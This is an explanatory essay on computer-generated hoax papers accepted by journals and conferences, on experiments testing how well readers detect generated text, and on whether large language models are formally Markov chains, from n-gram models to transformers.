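Nate Eldredge, a mathematician then at Cornell University, built Mathgen in 2012 to generate pure mathematics papers, using some of SCIgen's code. He explains that, like SCIgen, it uses a handwritten context-free grammar. One sentence it generated was "Suppose every quasi-reducible, Euclidean, multiplicative homeomorphism is globally Hadamard-Chern." Homeomorphisms exist, and Hadamard and Chern were real mathematicians, but "globally Hadamard-Chern" means nothing.

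Eldredge looked through his spam folder for the journal with the most impressive title, as he explained in Harvey Mudd College's *Alumnus Spoofs Math Journal With Computer-Generated Paper* (2012), and chose *Advances in Pure Mathematics*. On 3 August 2012 he sent the journal "Independent, Negative, Canonically Turing Arrows of Equations and Problems in Applied Formal PDE", under the name Marcie Rathke of the University of Southern North Dakota at Hoople. According to his announcement, excerpted in the Open Access Tracking Project's *Mathgen paper accepted!* (2014), the journal accepted the paper ten days later and asked for $500.

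ScienceBlogs' *Fast veröffentlichter Schwachsinn* (2012) reproduces the acceptance letter, which congratulated Rathke and passed on five comments from a referee. The referee could not find the main idea in the abstract. The other comments asked the author to explain the notation, prove Theorem 2.4, show "the specific proving processes" for Propositions 3.3 and 3.4, and follow the journal's format. Proposition 3.3 states that "every everywhere normal, almost non-Riemann vector is regular". Its entire proof is "This is obvious", and the proof of Proposition 3.4 is "This is clear."

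The comments couldn't have been written from the abstract alone, so somebody got at least as far as the third part of the paper. The referee noticed that the terms were undefined and the main results had no proofs, but treated both as omissions by the author. The comments don't mention the bibliography, which lists a 1994 paper by Michael Atiyah, a twentieth-century mathematician, and Leibniz, who died in 1716.

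Eldredge wrote joking replies to the referee in Rathke's name. Boing Boing's *Math journal accepts computer-generated nonsense paper* (2012) quotes one, in which he called the proofs of the two propositions "entirely sufficient". Boing Boing reported that the editors seemed satisfied with the replies, but that doesn't fit Eldredge's own account. In *On "provisional acceptance"*, a post on his blog That's Mathematics!, he wrote that he had not pursued the matter beyond the first letter. He explained in *Thanks but no thanks* that he did not want the journal to profit, that it required a Word document, and that adding more garbage to satisfy the referee "would hurt the paper's stochastic purity".

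Some readers thought the letter was a polite rejection, since nobody could make the requested changes without writing a different paper. Eldredge replied that provisional acceptance in mathematics normally means the referee thinks the paper is worth publishing and its faults can be fixed. A referee who thinks a paper is hopeless rejects it at once, because otherwise the author will keep sending it back with small changes. He believed that a few more random definitions and proofs, plus the fee, would have got the paper published, but conceded that nobody would ever know. The letter says the paper "has been accepted", which fits his interpretation better than the polite-rejection theory.

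Boing Boing concluded that scientists are no better than humanities scholars at telling nonsense from scholarship. Eldredge disagreed in *Why Marcie Rathke is not Alan Sokal*. He argued that mathematicians often cannot follow work outside their specialty but know when they are lost, and that any of them would have seen that this paper was absurd. He thought the referee had recognised it as junk and recommended it anyway.

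The comments only partly support him. They show that the referee did not understand the paper, but the request for the "factual meanings" of the notation suggests that the referee thought it had some. The referee may have recognized the paper as junk and passed it because the journal earns money from acceptances, or may have been fooled into thinking that a real mathematician had explained real work badly.

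The mathematician Stefan Friedl then got a Mathgen paper accepted by the *Journal of Algebra and Number Theory Academia*, which charges subscribers $300 a year and authors $20 a page. In *Another Mathgen paper accepted*, Eldredge reproduces the referee's report, which calls the results "original, new and interesting" and requests no changes. The report doesn't refer to the paper's contents, so it is weaker evidence that anyone read the paper than the complaints about Rathke's paper are. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracting five papers because of clear evidence* (2021) lists five published papers with signs of SCIgen, Mathgen or a similar program, including "Newton Categories for a Solvable Element".

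### A lichen that cures cancer

The journalist John Bohannon ran a much larger test for *Science* in 2013. He wrote a template for a paper reporting that a molecule from a lichen stops the growth of a type of cancer cell, and a program filled in the molecule, lichen and cell type from lists. He also invented the authors and their institutions, such as Ocorrafoo Cobange of the Wassee Institute of Medicine (Hawkes, 2013, *Spoof research paper is accepted by 157 journals*). Bohannon sent versions of the paper to 304 open-access journals, which are free to read and often charge authors to publish.

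Unlike SCIgen's papers, these made sense, but they contained serious mistakes and described experiments that never took place. According to the text, larger doses had a larger effect, but the graph showed the same effect at every dose. Anyone who compared the graph with its caption could have caught this.

Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013) reports that 157 journals accepted the paper and 98 rejected it, an acceptance rate of 62%. Another 29 journals seemed to be defunct, and 20 were still considering the paper. Bohannon found signs of review at only 106 journals, and about 70% of those accepted the paper. Reviewers pointed out its scientific problems in just 36 cases, and in 16 of those the journal still accepted it.

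About 74 acceptances followed some kind of review. The other 83 or so came without any sign of one, so those journals may have accepted the paper without anyone reading it. Of the journals that did review it, 16 accepted it despite their reviewers' objections. That leaves about 58 acceptances, or 37% of the total, in which a reviewer may have read the paper and missed its faults. The true number is probably lower, because many of the reviews dealt only with layout and language.

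The best-known objection is that Bohannon sent nothing to subscription journals. Brembs, a neurobiologist, pointed this out the next day. Bohannon agreed that it was a limitation and told Retraction Watch that he had considered including such journals, but that they take too long to reply. His results therefore show that many open-access journals had very low standards, but not that charging authors lowers a journal's standards. The journals also differed widely. Hawkes reports that *PLoS One* and two Hindawi journals rejected the paper.

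Bohannon also sent no sound papers, so nobody can calculate how strongly an acceptance from these journals indicates that a paper is sound. If they accept 90% of sound papers, which is a guess, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.62, or about 1.5.

### Three hours in nuclear physics

In October 2016 Christoph Bartneck of the University of Canterbury in New Zealand received an invitation to submit a paper to the International Conference on Atomic and Nuclear Physics. He knew almost nothing about the subject, so he let his phone's software write the text. In *iOS Just Got A Paper On Nuclear Physics Accepted*, Bartneck explains that he started each sentence with "Atomic" or "Nuclear" and then picked autocomplete suggestions at random. Autocomplete is a language model too, since it predicts likely next words from what the user has typed. He added an illustration from Wikipedia, some references and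 a false name, Iris Pear. ("Iris" is Siri, the name of Apple's assistant, backwards.)

A scientific conference took three hours to accept a nuclear physics abstract written using only autocorrect. The Christian Science Monitor's *Who's Iris Pear?* quotes a sentence from it that begins "Nuclear energy is not a nuclear nuclear power to the nuclear nuclear program". News stories such as Uria (2016), *Nuclear physics paper written using only autocorrect accepted at scientific conference*, called the abstract a paper.

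The text isn't fluent, so its acceptance isn't evidence that fluent nonsense fools physicists. Anyone who glanced at the quoted sentence would have known something was wrong, and the obvious explanation is that nobody looked. If the same conference had accepted a SCIgen paper, we would therefore have learned nothing about SCIgen.

### Real physics titles and fake ones

In 2010 the physicist David Simmons-Duffin created the snarXiv, which uses a context-free grammar to generate titles and abstracts in theoretical particle physics. He then made a game called arXiv vs. snarXiv, in which players see the title of a real arXiv paper next to a generated one and have to pick the real one. In the first six months, people in 67 countries made more than 750,000 guesses and got 59% right. Random guessing would have given 50%.

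A single guess is therefore weak evidence. If a player picks a title as the real one, the odds that it is real rise from 1:1 to 59:41, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4.

The 59% average may understate players' skill. Simmons-Duffin designed the game to show real papers more often if people tended to get them wrong, which lowers the average. The hardest real titles included "Highlights of the Theory" and "Heterotic on Half-flat", which players correctly chose only 26% of the time. Physicists write titles for colleagues who know the jargon, and Simmons-Duffin observed that his generator was more grammatical than they were. Players who trusted the smoother title would often have been wrong, so the score depends partly on how strange real physics titles sound.

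Titles are also the easiest part of a paper to fake. A grammar can produce ten plausible words from a single pattern, but it usually fails where separate statements have to fit together, for example when a conclusion needs to follow from a result, and a title is too short for that. Longer samples also let a reader combine many weak clues. If someone saw 101 pairs of titles, with all the real ones on the same side, and had an independent 0.59 probability of getting each pair right, the majority of their guesses would identify the real side about 97% of the time.

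Practice helps as well. Two players at the University of Colorado at Boulder averaged 85% over 1,215 guesses. They may have known a lot of physics or learned to recognize patterns in the generator's output.

### Profound sentences from random words

The players of that game knew one title in each pair was fake. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) gave people generated sentences without warning them and asked how profound the sentences were. The sentences, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", came from websites that put random buzzwords in grammatical order.

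In the first of four studies, 280 students rated ten of these sentences from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"). The average was 2.6, about midway between "somewhat profound" and "fairly profound". Just over a quarter of the students gave the sentences an average of 3 or more.

Later studies also had people rate conventionally profound sayings, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain", and plain facts, such as "Newborn babies require constant attention". The sayings scored somewhat higher than the random sentences, and the plain facts scored much lower. These ratings don't show that people thought the nonsense was truer than the facts, because someone can reasonably call a plain fact "not at all profound", and the scale had no option for "this means nothing".

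People who did better on tests of analytic thinking rated the nonsense lower. Questions on these tests typically have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The correlation was weaker for the sayings and the plain facts, so the analytic thinkers were not simply rating everything low. But the correlation with the nonsense ratings was only moderate, and it does not establish that thinking harder would have changed anyone's rating.

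A reader can also give a random sentence a meaning. "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" could mean that a person at peace is less troubled by the world. This is easy with one vague sentence because no other sentence rules the interpretation out.

### Reviews from a machine

In *Your Paper has been Accepted, Rejected, or whatever* (2016), Andrea De Lorenzo, Alberto Bartoli and two colleagues at the University of Trieste generated peer reviews from 168 human reviews of 48 papers. Their program takes sentences from the human reviews and replaces the technical terms with terms from the paper supposedly under review. It keeps the sentences whose tone fits the verdict the user wants, then picks one suitable for the opening, three for the middle and one for the end.

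In one experiment, 16 people saw the title of a paper and ten short reviews, and judged whether each was a genuine human review of that paper. All the participants knew that they were looking for fakes, and half were professors, postdocs or doctoral students. For comparison, the researchers included reviews from a Markov chain of order 2, the method behind Mark V. Shaney.

| Kind of review | Judged genuine | Likelihood ratio of a "genuine" verdict |
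|---|---|---|
| Real review of the paper | About 85% | – |
| Sentences recombined by the program | About 30% | 0.85 / 0.30 = 2.8 |
| Markov chain | About 10% | 0.85 / 0.10 = 8.5 |

The last column compares a real review with each kind of fake. The readers' approval is about three times stronger evidence that a review isn't Markov text than that it isn't the program's, because they rejected far more of the Markov text. But with only 16 readers, the exact figures are uncertain.

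Eric Medvet, one of the four researchers, told Times Higher Education that some sentences, such as advice to identify the key assumptions in the modelling, would suit almost any review. A program can therefore put such a sentence in the right place without any information about whether the paper has that fault, as can a human reviewer who has not read the paper.

The other experiment tested whether generated reviews could influence a decision. Thirteen people saw a paper's title and three short reviews with their recommendations, some real and some generated, and decided whether to accept the paper. A generated review disagreed with a real one in 52 cases, and in 13 of these (25%) the decision matched the generated review.

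Bartoli and colleagues describe this as manipulating the outcome, which overstates the result. The participants could not read the paper, and someone who tossed a coin to choose between two conflicting recommendations would have sided with the fake half the time. To find out whether the fakes changed any decisions, the researchers would have had to show other people the same forms without the fake reviews. Participants named a generated review as the most influential in 26% of cases, a real review of the paper in 52%, and a real review of some other paper in 22%. The fakes had some influence, but much less than reviews by people who had read the paper. The researchers expected any decent editorial process to catch such reviews.

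### When readers miss nonsense

Readers did badly when they had only a title, a single sentence or five sentences of a review. Contradictions are hard to see in a short sample, and readers can also miss them in a long one if they hurry. In an informal online test from 2026, *Readers spot AI writing 64% of the time*, accuracy rose from 55% to 75% with reading time, although slow readers may also be more careful in general.

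These experiments give mixed evidence on whether familiarity with a subject helps readers spot nonsense. Novices in the Trieste study judged more generated reviews genuine than experienced academics did. But when making decisions, experienced participants sided with the fake review in 4 cases out of 16 and novices in 5 out of 21, which is nearly the same rate. University players of arXiv vs. snarXiv scored 59%, the same as everyone else, though most of them were probably not particle physicists. Expertise helps most when a text makes claims that an expert can check, and a title or a vague piece of advice contains few of these.

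Experts can make nonsense look better by connecting it with what they know. Lipton and Regan (2012), in *Mathematical Mischief Night*, entered their names into Mathgen and got an abstract that they said looked "suspiciously good". The two theoretical computer scientists connected its terms with their own research in number theory, their recent blog post about factoring, and Ryan and Virginia Williams' use of triangles in matrix multiplication. They were joking, for Halloween, and knew that a program had written the abstract. The connections were real but came from the readers. Regan said it was their first and only try, but admitted that they would not have posted an abstract unrelated to their work. A mathematician asked in the comments whether "Eratosthenes polytopes" existed.

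A reviewer has more reason than the readers in these experiments did to assume that a text means something, because nearly all submissions come from people trying to report real work. Suppose one submission in 10,000 is generated, and a reviewer finds a passage that is 100 times more likely to appear in a generated paper than in a human-written one. The odds that the paper is generated are only about 1 to 100. Without further evidence, the reviewer is right to conclude that a person wrote it badly, but that is no reason to accept the paper. Rathke's referee had already found a main theorem without a proof, which is enough to reject a mathematics paper whoever wrote it.

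## Whether a large language model is a Markov chain

The hoaxes and experiments described so far tested readers and venues. People who cite them against ChatGPT often also claim that a large language model is itself just a Markov chain, like Mark V. Shaney with a bigger table. A language model with a fixed maximum context length is a Markov chain in the exact mathematical sense. But it doesn't contain a bigger table, and how well the comparison holds depends on what it has instead.

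### Contexts as states

A Markov chain moves between states, and the probabilities for its next move depend only on its present state. Mark V. Shaney's state was the last two words it had written. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, apply the same description to any model that takes up to K tokens as context and outputs probabilities for the next token. Each possible context is a state. Each new token is added to the end of the context, and once the context is full, the oldest token is dropped.

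Their example has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a context of up to three tokens, so there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible contexts. They trained a small network on 40 digits that followed a simple rule, then recorded the probabilities it output for each context. If the context is 011 and the network outputs 0, the next context is 110. The resulting 14-by-14 table describes the network's behavior completely, so anyone with the table and some random numbers could generate digits exactly as the network does.

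Now take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000, which is short by current standards. The number of full contexts is

50,000^1,000 ≈ 10^4,699

and each would need a row of 50,000 probabilities. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, Zekri and colleagues put the number of entries at about 10^9,632, while its training text had 5 × 10^11 tokens.

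Most of these contexts are gibberish, but leaving them out doesn't help much. A thousand tokens of English are roughly 4,000 characters. At Shannon's estimate of one bit per letter, there are about 2^4,000, or 10^1,204, plausible texts of that length. Five trillion tokens of text contain at most five trillion of them, so counting can never fill the table. The important thing about a language model is how it calculates probabilities for contexts that never occurred in its training text.

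### A label that fits every computer

The term "Markov chain" causes confusion because many people use it only for chains that a program builds by counting. In an online discussion, *How are Markov chains so different from tiny LLMs?*, someone had trained a chain of order 3 on a single article about ageing and thought its output was at least as good as that of very small neural models. The sample includes "a large medical database of the joints are risk factors". One commenter objected that Markov chains can only output sequences from their source. Another replied that this describes only one way of deriving a chain from a text, though the most straightforward one.

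The equivalence holds whatever is inside the model. It covers a program that outputs "the" forever, and would also cover one that output only correct proofs. Learning that a model is a Markov chain is therefore no evidence either way about its competence. A laptop with no outside input is also a Markov chain, if its state is the entire contents of its memory, and it can do arithmetic. The textbook description of Markov chains as "memoryless" means only that nothing outside the present state affects the next step. For a large language model, the present state is the whole context.

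Because the context is finite, Chomsky's objection about nested pairs still applies in principle, although a context of 1,000 tokens cannot hold enough open pairs to use up the states. A token that has dropped out of the context also stops affecting the output directly. A system that saves notes in a file and reads them back later can get around this, but then its state must include the file.

Zekri and colleagues also prove that every such chain eventually forgets its prompt, in the sense that the probability of each context settles to a value that doesn't depend on the starting point. Their toy network needed about 300 steps at an ordinary setting. For a real model the guarantee is useless. It depends on the smallest probability of getting from one full context to another in K steps. Since 10^4,699 destinations share a total probability of 1, the smallest probability is at most 10^−4,699,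 and the guarantee has no force for at least the first 10^4,700 tokens. (For a comparison with larger models, the researchers set this probability at one in a million, which is far too high.)

### Probabilities for combinations that never occurred

Builders of n-gram models faced the same problem on a smaller scale. Raw counts give unseen word combinations a probability of zero. This did no harm in Mark V. Shaney, but a translation program has to compare sentences that nobody has written before, and a single zero makes the probability of a whole sentence zero.

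The simplest remedy is to add 1 to every count, including the zeros. The 21-word text about the dog, the sister and the park has 11 different words, and "dog" follows "took my" twice while "sister" follows it once. Adding 1 to each of the 11 counts raises their total from 3 to 14, so the probability of "dog" falls from 2/3 to 3/14. The nine words that never followed "took my" now share 9/14 of the probability, or 64%. Singh (2023), in *N-Grams and Language Models*, identifies this as the method's weakness, since there are so many zeros that it takes too much probability away from what did occur.

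Backoff is less crude. If a run of words never occurred, the program drops the first word and tries again with the shorter run, at a penalty. In the same text, "sister to the" occurs once, followed by "dance." The run "sister to the park." never occurs, but "to the" occurs three times, once followed by "park." With a penalty factor of 0.4, the calculation is:

score of "park." = 0.4 × count("to the park.") / count("to the") = 0.4 × 1/3 ≈ 0.13

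"Vet." gets the same score, and "dance." keeps its score of 1. If the program chooses among the three places in proportion to these scores, the sister goes to the dance about 79% of the time and to the vet and the park about 10.5% each.

*Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, a patent application by Brants, Dean and colleagues (2008), describes this method. The large language models of the title are n-gram models. The scores don't add up to 1, so they are not true probabilities, but they take little computation. Kneser–Ney smoothing calculates a separate factor for each context so that the probabilities do add up to 1. When it shortens a context, it also uses the number of different words the candidate has followed. "Francisco" may be common in a newspaper, but it nearly always follows "San", so it is a poor guess after any other word.

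These backoff methods all handle an unfamiliar context by discarding part of it. Given "I took my cousin to the", a program whose training text lacked "cousin" predicts from "to the". A neural network converts each token into a list of numbers, and training tends to produce similar lists for words used in similar ways. If "cousin" occurred elsewhere in the training text, the network can treat "my cousin" much like "my sister" without an example of the full phrase. Pereira's model with 16 classes did the same for a single word of context.

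### Trillions of words

In 2007 Thorsten Brants and four colleagues at Google applied a simple backoff method, which they called Stupid Backoff, to about two trillion tokens of text, counting runs of up to five tokens. Kneser–Ney smoothing required much more computation at the time. Heafield, Pouzyrevsky and colleagues report in *Scalable Modified Kneser-Ney Language Model Estimation* that Brants's team needed 400 machines and two days to process 31 billion words with it.

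The counts were for translation. Given a French sentence *f*, a system of this kind looks for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of

P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*)

The n-gram model supplies only the first factor, the probability of the sentence as English, which the system uses to make its output fluent. To preserve the meaning, the system relies on a separate translation model, which supplies the second factor, a measure of how well the English corresponds to the French.

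Heafield and colleagues processed 126 billion tokens of web text and found 59.8 billion different runs of five, almost one for every two tokens, so even at this scale the tables were far from complete. Adding the resulting model to a translation system raised its score on BLEU, a standard measure of similarity to human translations, by 0.8 points in each of three language pairs. *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* reports tests of runs of up to 20 words, in which performance levelled off at five to seven, so longer runs had seemed hardly worth counting.

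With far more text, longer runs became useful again. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) indexed five trillion tokens and removed the limit on run length. Its program finds the longest stretch at the end of the prompt that occurs anywhere in the indexed text, and predicts from whatever came next there. It uses a suffix array instead of a table of counts. The array lists every position in the text, sorted by the text that starts there, so all the occurrences of "sister to the" are next to each other. To find them, the program checks whether the phrase comes before or after the middle of the list, keeps that half, and repeats. Forty halvings are enough for a trillion entries.

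They tested prediction on human-written documents using a smaller index of 360 billion tokens, after removing documents that overlapped with the test. A prediction counted as correct if the program gave the actual next token a probability above one half.

| Prediction based on | Share of next tokens correct |
|---|---|
| Runs of up to five tokens | 29% |
| The longest match, whatever its length | 47% |
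| The longest match, if it had at least 15 tokens | More than 75% |
| The longest match, if only one token ever followed it | 75% |

A program that only looked up earlier text could therefore predict nearly half of the tokens in new documents. It was good at finishing long words, common phrases and names, such as "Trinity College" after "educated at Tr", but poor at predicting the first token of a name, which depends on facts about the subject. Because so many tokens are easy to predict, a high average score for next-token prediction is weak evidence of knowledge.

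Combining the lookup with a neural model improved prediction further. Perplexity, which measures a model's uncertainty as the number of equally likely tokens it would be choosing between, fell from 4.65 to 3.95 for Meta's Llama 2 70B on one set of test documents. But in preliminary experiments the combination didn't help with writing new text and could make it worse, because the lookup sometimes supplied an irrelevant token and the text then went off topic. A bad guess does no further damage when a model is predicting a human document, because the next prediction starts from the human's actual words, but a model writing new text has to continue from its own mistakes.

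### Shakespeare and the Linux kernel

A disagreement from 2015 shows which kinds of fluent text require more than a table of short sequences. In May of that year, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karpathy, 2015) presented text generated by networks that read one character at a time. A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, called its hidden state, which it updates after each character and uses to predict the next character. A network trained on Shakespeare's works produced speeches for named characters, including the line "Well, your wit is in the care of side and that." Karpathy joked that he could barely tell the samples from actual Shakespeare.

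Goldberg, in *The unreasonable effectiveness of Character-level Language Models*, replied that most readers were impressed for the wrong reasons. He wrote a Markov generator in about 30 lines of Python, with no smoothing, and trained it on the same Shakespeare file. At order 4 the output already read like English, and at orders 7 and 10 he thought it was as good as Karpathy's. He judged this by eye, and at order 10 the program probably copied a good deal. Even so, the comparison showed that passable imitation Shakespeare is poor evidence of anything special in a network.

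Karpathy had also trained networks on 474 megabytes of Linux source code, and their output had correctly nested brackets and proper indentation. Goldberg's generator produced junk from Linux code at order 10 and did quite nicely at order 20, but it still got brackets and indentation wrong. A closing bracket can come hundreds of characters after its partner, well outside the generator's context. Goldberg noted that a programmer could add a record of open brackets to the Markov model, but a person would have to think of it. He was impressed that the network had learned to do this from the text, provided that Karpathy had not chosen unusually good samples.

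Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, then measured the difference. They compared recurrent networks with an n-gram model that had Kneser–Ney smoothing and 20 characters of context. Their losses, converted into Shannon's bits per character, were:

| Test text | Recurrent network | N-gram model |
|---|---|---|
| *War and Peace* | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| Linux code | 1.21 | 1.28 |

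The averages are close because most characters can be predicted from the few before them. For closing curly brackets, which end a block of code, the gap depended on the distance from the opening bracket. Within 20 characters, the network did only slightly better than the n-gram model. Beyond that, the n-gram model could only guess at a constant rate, while the network's advantage grew up to about 60 characters and then slowly shrank. The n-gram model took up three gigabytes, while a network took up at most 11 megabytes.

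The researchers also examined the networks' hidden states. One number in the hidden state changed when the text entered a quotation and changed back when it left. This pattern held over some 230 characters, although training could directly adjust the network only for connections spanning up to 100 characters. This is better evidence than the samples because it shows part of the calculation that produced them.

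The output still lacked substance. The generated code used variables that it had never defined, and one function checked whether a variable was equal to itself. Karpathy and Johnson also trained a network on an algebraic geometry textbook. The network produced plausible-looking pages of mathematics that began a proof and ended it as a lemma, and in one place had only "Proof omitted." The mathematics was no better than Mathgen's. Nested brackets show that a network can do more than a short Markov chain, but mathematics and programming require much more than that.

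### How much of a network's output looks like n-grams

Early in training, a network behaves much like an n-gram model. Karpathy and colleagues compared their network's predictions with those of simpler networks limited to the last one, two, three or four characters. Its predictions were at first most like those of the one-character network, then like those of the two-, three- and four-character networks in turn. Making a network 26 times larger removed about 44,000 errors on *War and Peace*, and an n-gram model with at most nine characters of context could have corrected 81% of these. The researchers took this as some evidence that larger networks would not be enough and that progress might require new designs. The transformer, the design that large language models use, arrived in 2017.

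Liu and colleagues checked how often text generated by transformers agreed with their lookup program. The rate was similar to that for human writing. It rose slightly with model size, which they took as a sign that larger models memorise more. When a model always chose its most probable token, its output matched longer stretches of the indexed text than human writing did. So models do copy, and some settings make them copy more. But a lookup table could also have predicted much of what people write, so predicting much of a text this way does not show that a lookup table wrote it.

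Alabdulmohsin and Steiner (2025), in *A Tale of Two Structures*, looked at structure over longer distances. In human writing, how predictable the text is at one point is related to how predictable it is much further on, and the relation doesn't stop at any particular distance. A chain with a few words of context soon loses this relation. Text from three language models had it, on average more strongly than human writing, though the models' results varied more widely. The models were fairly small or old by 2025. The researchers also cut every text to 400 tokens, so this is evidence about paragraphs, not whole papers.

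### Counting inside the prompt

Some experiments reverse the usual question and ask whether a network can work out a Markov chain for itself. The prompt is a string of symbols from a chain whose probabilities the network has to infer. Here is a short one:

> A B A B B A B A A

A appears four times before the final A, followed three times by B and once by A, so the obvious estimate is a 3/4 probability that B comes next. A string from a different chain would require a different answer, so the network can't rely on one memorised table of probabilities. It has to count, or do something equivalent, for each string.

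Edelman and colleagues studied this in 2024 by training a transformer on samples from chains of order 1. *Context-Aware Regularization with Markovian Integration for Attention-Based Nucleotide Analysis* (2025) attributes the ability to "statistical induction heads". An induction head is a part of a transformer that finds earlier occurrences of the current token and uses what came after them. A statistical induction head combines many occurrences into proportions, as in the count above.

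Zekri and colleagues tested language models from 2023 and 2024 that had been trained on ordinary text. They report that the models inferred Markov chains from a prompt better than a counting method with the best possible worst-case guarantee. This can happen because a method designed for the hardest chains may do worse than others on ordinary ones. The result shows that a general language model can estimate probabilities from a string it has just received.

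The first half of Mark V. Shaney's program inferred a Markov chain from a source text, using a procedure its programmers wrote, and the program could do nothing else with a text. A transformer that infers a chain from its prompt carries out a similar procedure that nobody programmed. It could not have stored an answer for every prompt, because there are 2^1,000, or about 10^301, strings of 1,000 As and Bs.

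The transformer is still a Markov chain while it does this. Each possible string is a state, and its row in the transition matrix contains the right estimate, such as 3/4 for B. The formal description gives these probabilities but not how the model arrives at them.

A single output doesn't reveal this either. Suppose a program continues "37 + 48 =" with "85". Infini-gram could do so if the sum appeared somewhere in its five trillion tokens. A network could have memorised the sum or added the numbers. Asking for the sum of two random 20-digit numbers can separate these possibilities. There are about 10^40 such pairs, so almost none can have appeared in any training text. Correct answers to a series of these sums rule out lookup, though they don't show how the network added the numbers.

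## The argument from old generators, from GPT-2 to Galactica

### Better babblers

A long sum is a good test of a program, but most people first encountered neural networks' prose by reading samples. By 2019 the samples were good enough to start an argument about what lay behind them, and people cited ELIZA and the n-gram generators as precedents.

The economist Robin Hanson had made a large part of the argument two years earlier, in *Better Babblers* (2017). He treats the ability to write as knowledge of which words go together. A program can learn by counting the simplest correlations, which are between a word and the one or two before it. With more data and better statistics, it can learn some correlations among more words. Experts also rely on what Hanson calls "deep" structures of concepts, which don't reduce to correlations between a few words.

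Hanson calls talk that relies mostly on the simple correlations "babbling", and most of his examples are human. After eighteen years of grading essays, he thought the median student learned which words belong together and which combinations sound good. Most students usually got an exam question wrong if the word associations suggested a different answer from the concepts. He also heard babbling in polite conversation and inspirational TED talks. He expected machines to get better at it "slowly", until schools had to work harder to stop students from handing in machine-written essays. Schools now have that problem, and it arrived faster than he suggested.

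In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 with samples it had selected. The best known is a news story about unicorns, which names the animals after their "distinctive horn" and in the next sentence gives them four horns. In a fantasy sample, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk. One essayist who read the samples that year found that they all looked normal when skimmed but made little sense when read carefully. Some of the essayist's acquaintances found nothing odd even when asked to look for faults. The essayist noticed absurdities in a sample about Spanish history but none in one about video games, a subject the essayist had no interest in. The essayist concluded that a program can imitate a style without being able to reason, and that people who aren't concentrating respond to the style.

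Both essays rest on anecdotes, but they add to the old cases the possibility that much human talk and reading also runs on word associations. If so, a fluent paragraph is weak evidence that its writer understood it, whether the writer is a person or a program. A better test for both, suggested by Hanson's exam question, is a question to which the obvious association gives the wrong answer. The bat-and-ball problem in Pennycook and colleagues' study of pseudo-profound sentences works the same way.

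### Parrots and the two competences

Bender, Gebru and colleagues gave the argument its slogan. Their paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) is mostly about the costs and biases of ever larger models, but one passage describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, with no reference to meaning. ("Stochastic" means random.)

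Bender, Gebru and colleagues base part of their case on how people read. Readers work out what a text means by picturing its writer, including what the writer believes and wants to get across. They do this by habit, even when nobody meant anything by the text, so they supply some of the coherence they find, as Lipton and Regan did when they connected a Mathgen abstract with their research. Bender and her colleagues recognise that n-gram models usually look back five words or fewer, while transformers can stay on topic for paragraphs, but they see this as a reason for more caution because longer coherent passages are more likely to mislead.

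The rest of the argument is that language models have no access to meaning, because a language pairs forms with meanings and the training data contain only the forms. Other researchers also found the test results of the time unconvincing. They had shown that models did well on some language-understanding tests by exploiting accidental clues, and did much worse without those clues.

The point about readers is well supported. The point about models needs further argument, because text also contains a lot of information about what it describes. Nobody can learn the taste of coffee from a description, but a large collection of sums with their answers contains all the evidence needed to work out addition. Whether a particular network does so has to be tested. Later training on problems with checkable answers also goes beyond imitating the form of existing text.

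Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, draw a more useful distinction between formal and functional competence. Formal competence is the ability to get the language itself right, such as writing "are" in "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table" even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which requires reasoning, factual knowledge, a sense of what other people know and want, and the ability to keep track of a changing situation.

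The distinction comes from neuroscience. The brain areas that process language respond when people read sentences, but not when they do arithmetic or follow a computer program. Some people who have lost nearly all their language after a stroke can still play chess and do arithmetic.

To show how formal competence developed, Mahowald and colleagues compare several models' continuations of "The meaning of life is". A trigram model trained on *Moby Dick* continues with "gulped and gone, bleeds with keenest anguish". GPT-2 writes grammatical sentences that make doubtful sense, and GPT-4 answers as a tactful person might. Mahowald and colleagues judge that the large models of the time had nearly human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence.

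They warn against inferring good thinking from good language, as ELIZA's users did, and against inferring bad language from bad thinking. A model that fails at multiplication may still have learned grammar properly. The brain studies show that language and thinking can be separate in people, so it is reasonable to test them separately in a network. The studies can't show how good a network might become at either.

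### From weak evidence to no competence

The argument from the old generators, as people use it against large language models, goes roughly like this:

1. Programs that understood nothing have produced text that people accepted as the work of a competent author.
2. People's acceptance of a text is therefore weak evidence that its author is competent.
3. The evidence that large language models are competent is that people accept their text.
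4. The evidence that they are competent is therefore weak.
5. Large language models are therefore not competent, and bigger ones won't be either.

The evidence for step 1 is weaker than the popular stories suggest. No account identifies a reviewer who read *Rooter* and believed it, and Mark V. Shaney's reputation rests largely on one paragraph in a magazine. The reviewers of the mostly generated paper on IPv6 headers are a better example. But step 2 does not depend on the old programs, because later studies of neural text support it much better.

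Step 3 describes how most people judged GPT-2, but it was already incomplete for GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper in which OpenAI presented GPT-3, reported results on many tasks besides writing. After a few examples, GPT-3 got 80% of three-digit additions right. OpenAI searched the training data for 2,000 such additions, written in two common ways, and found only 17, so the model was probably not repeating memorized answers. When it got a sum wrong, it had often failed to carry a 1, a mistake that people also make.

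Step 5 doesn't follow from the others, because weak evidence that a program can do something isn't evidence that it can't. We know that SCIgen can't do research because anyone can read its rules and see that none of them refers to an experiment. Nobody can read a large network's parameters that way, even though the network is formally a Markov chain. Step 5 therefore needs a separate argument about what such a network can learn. The claim about form and meaning is an attempt at one, but whether it is right doesn't depend on Mark V. Shaney or SCIgen.

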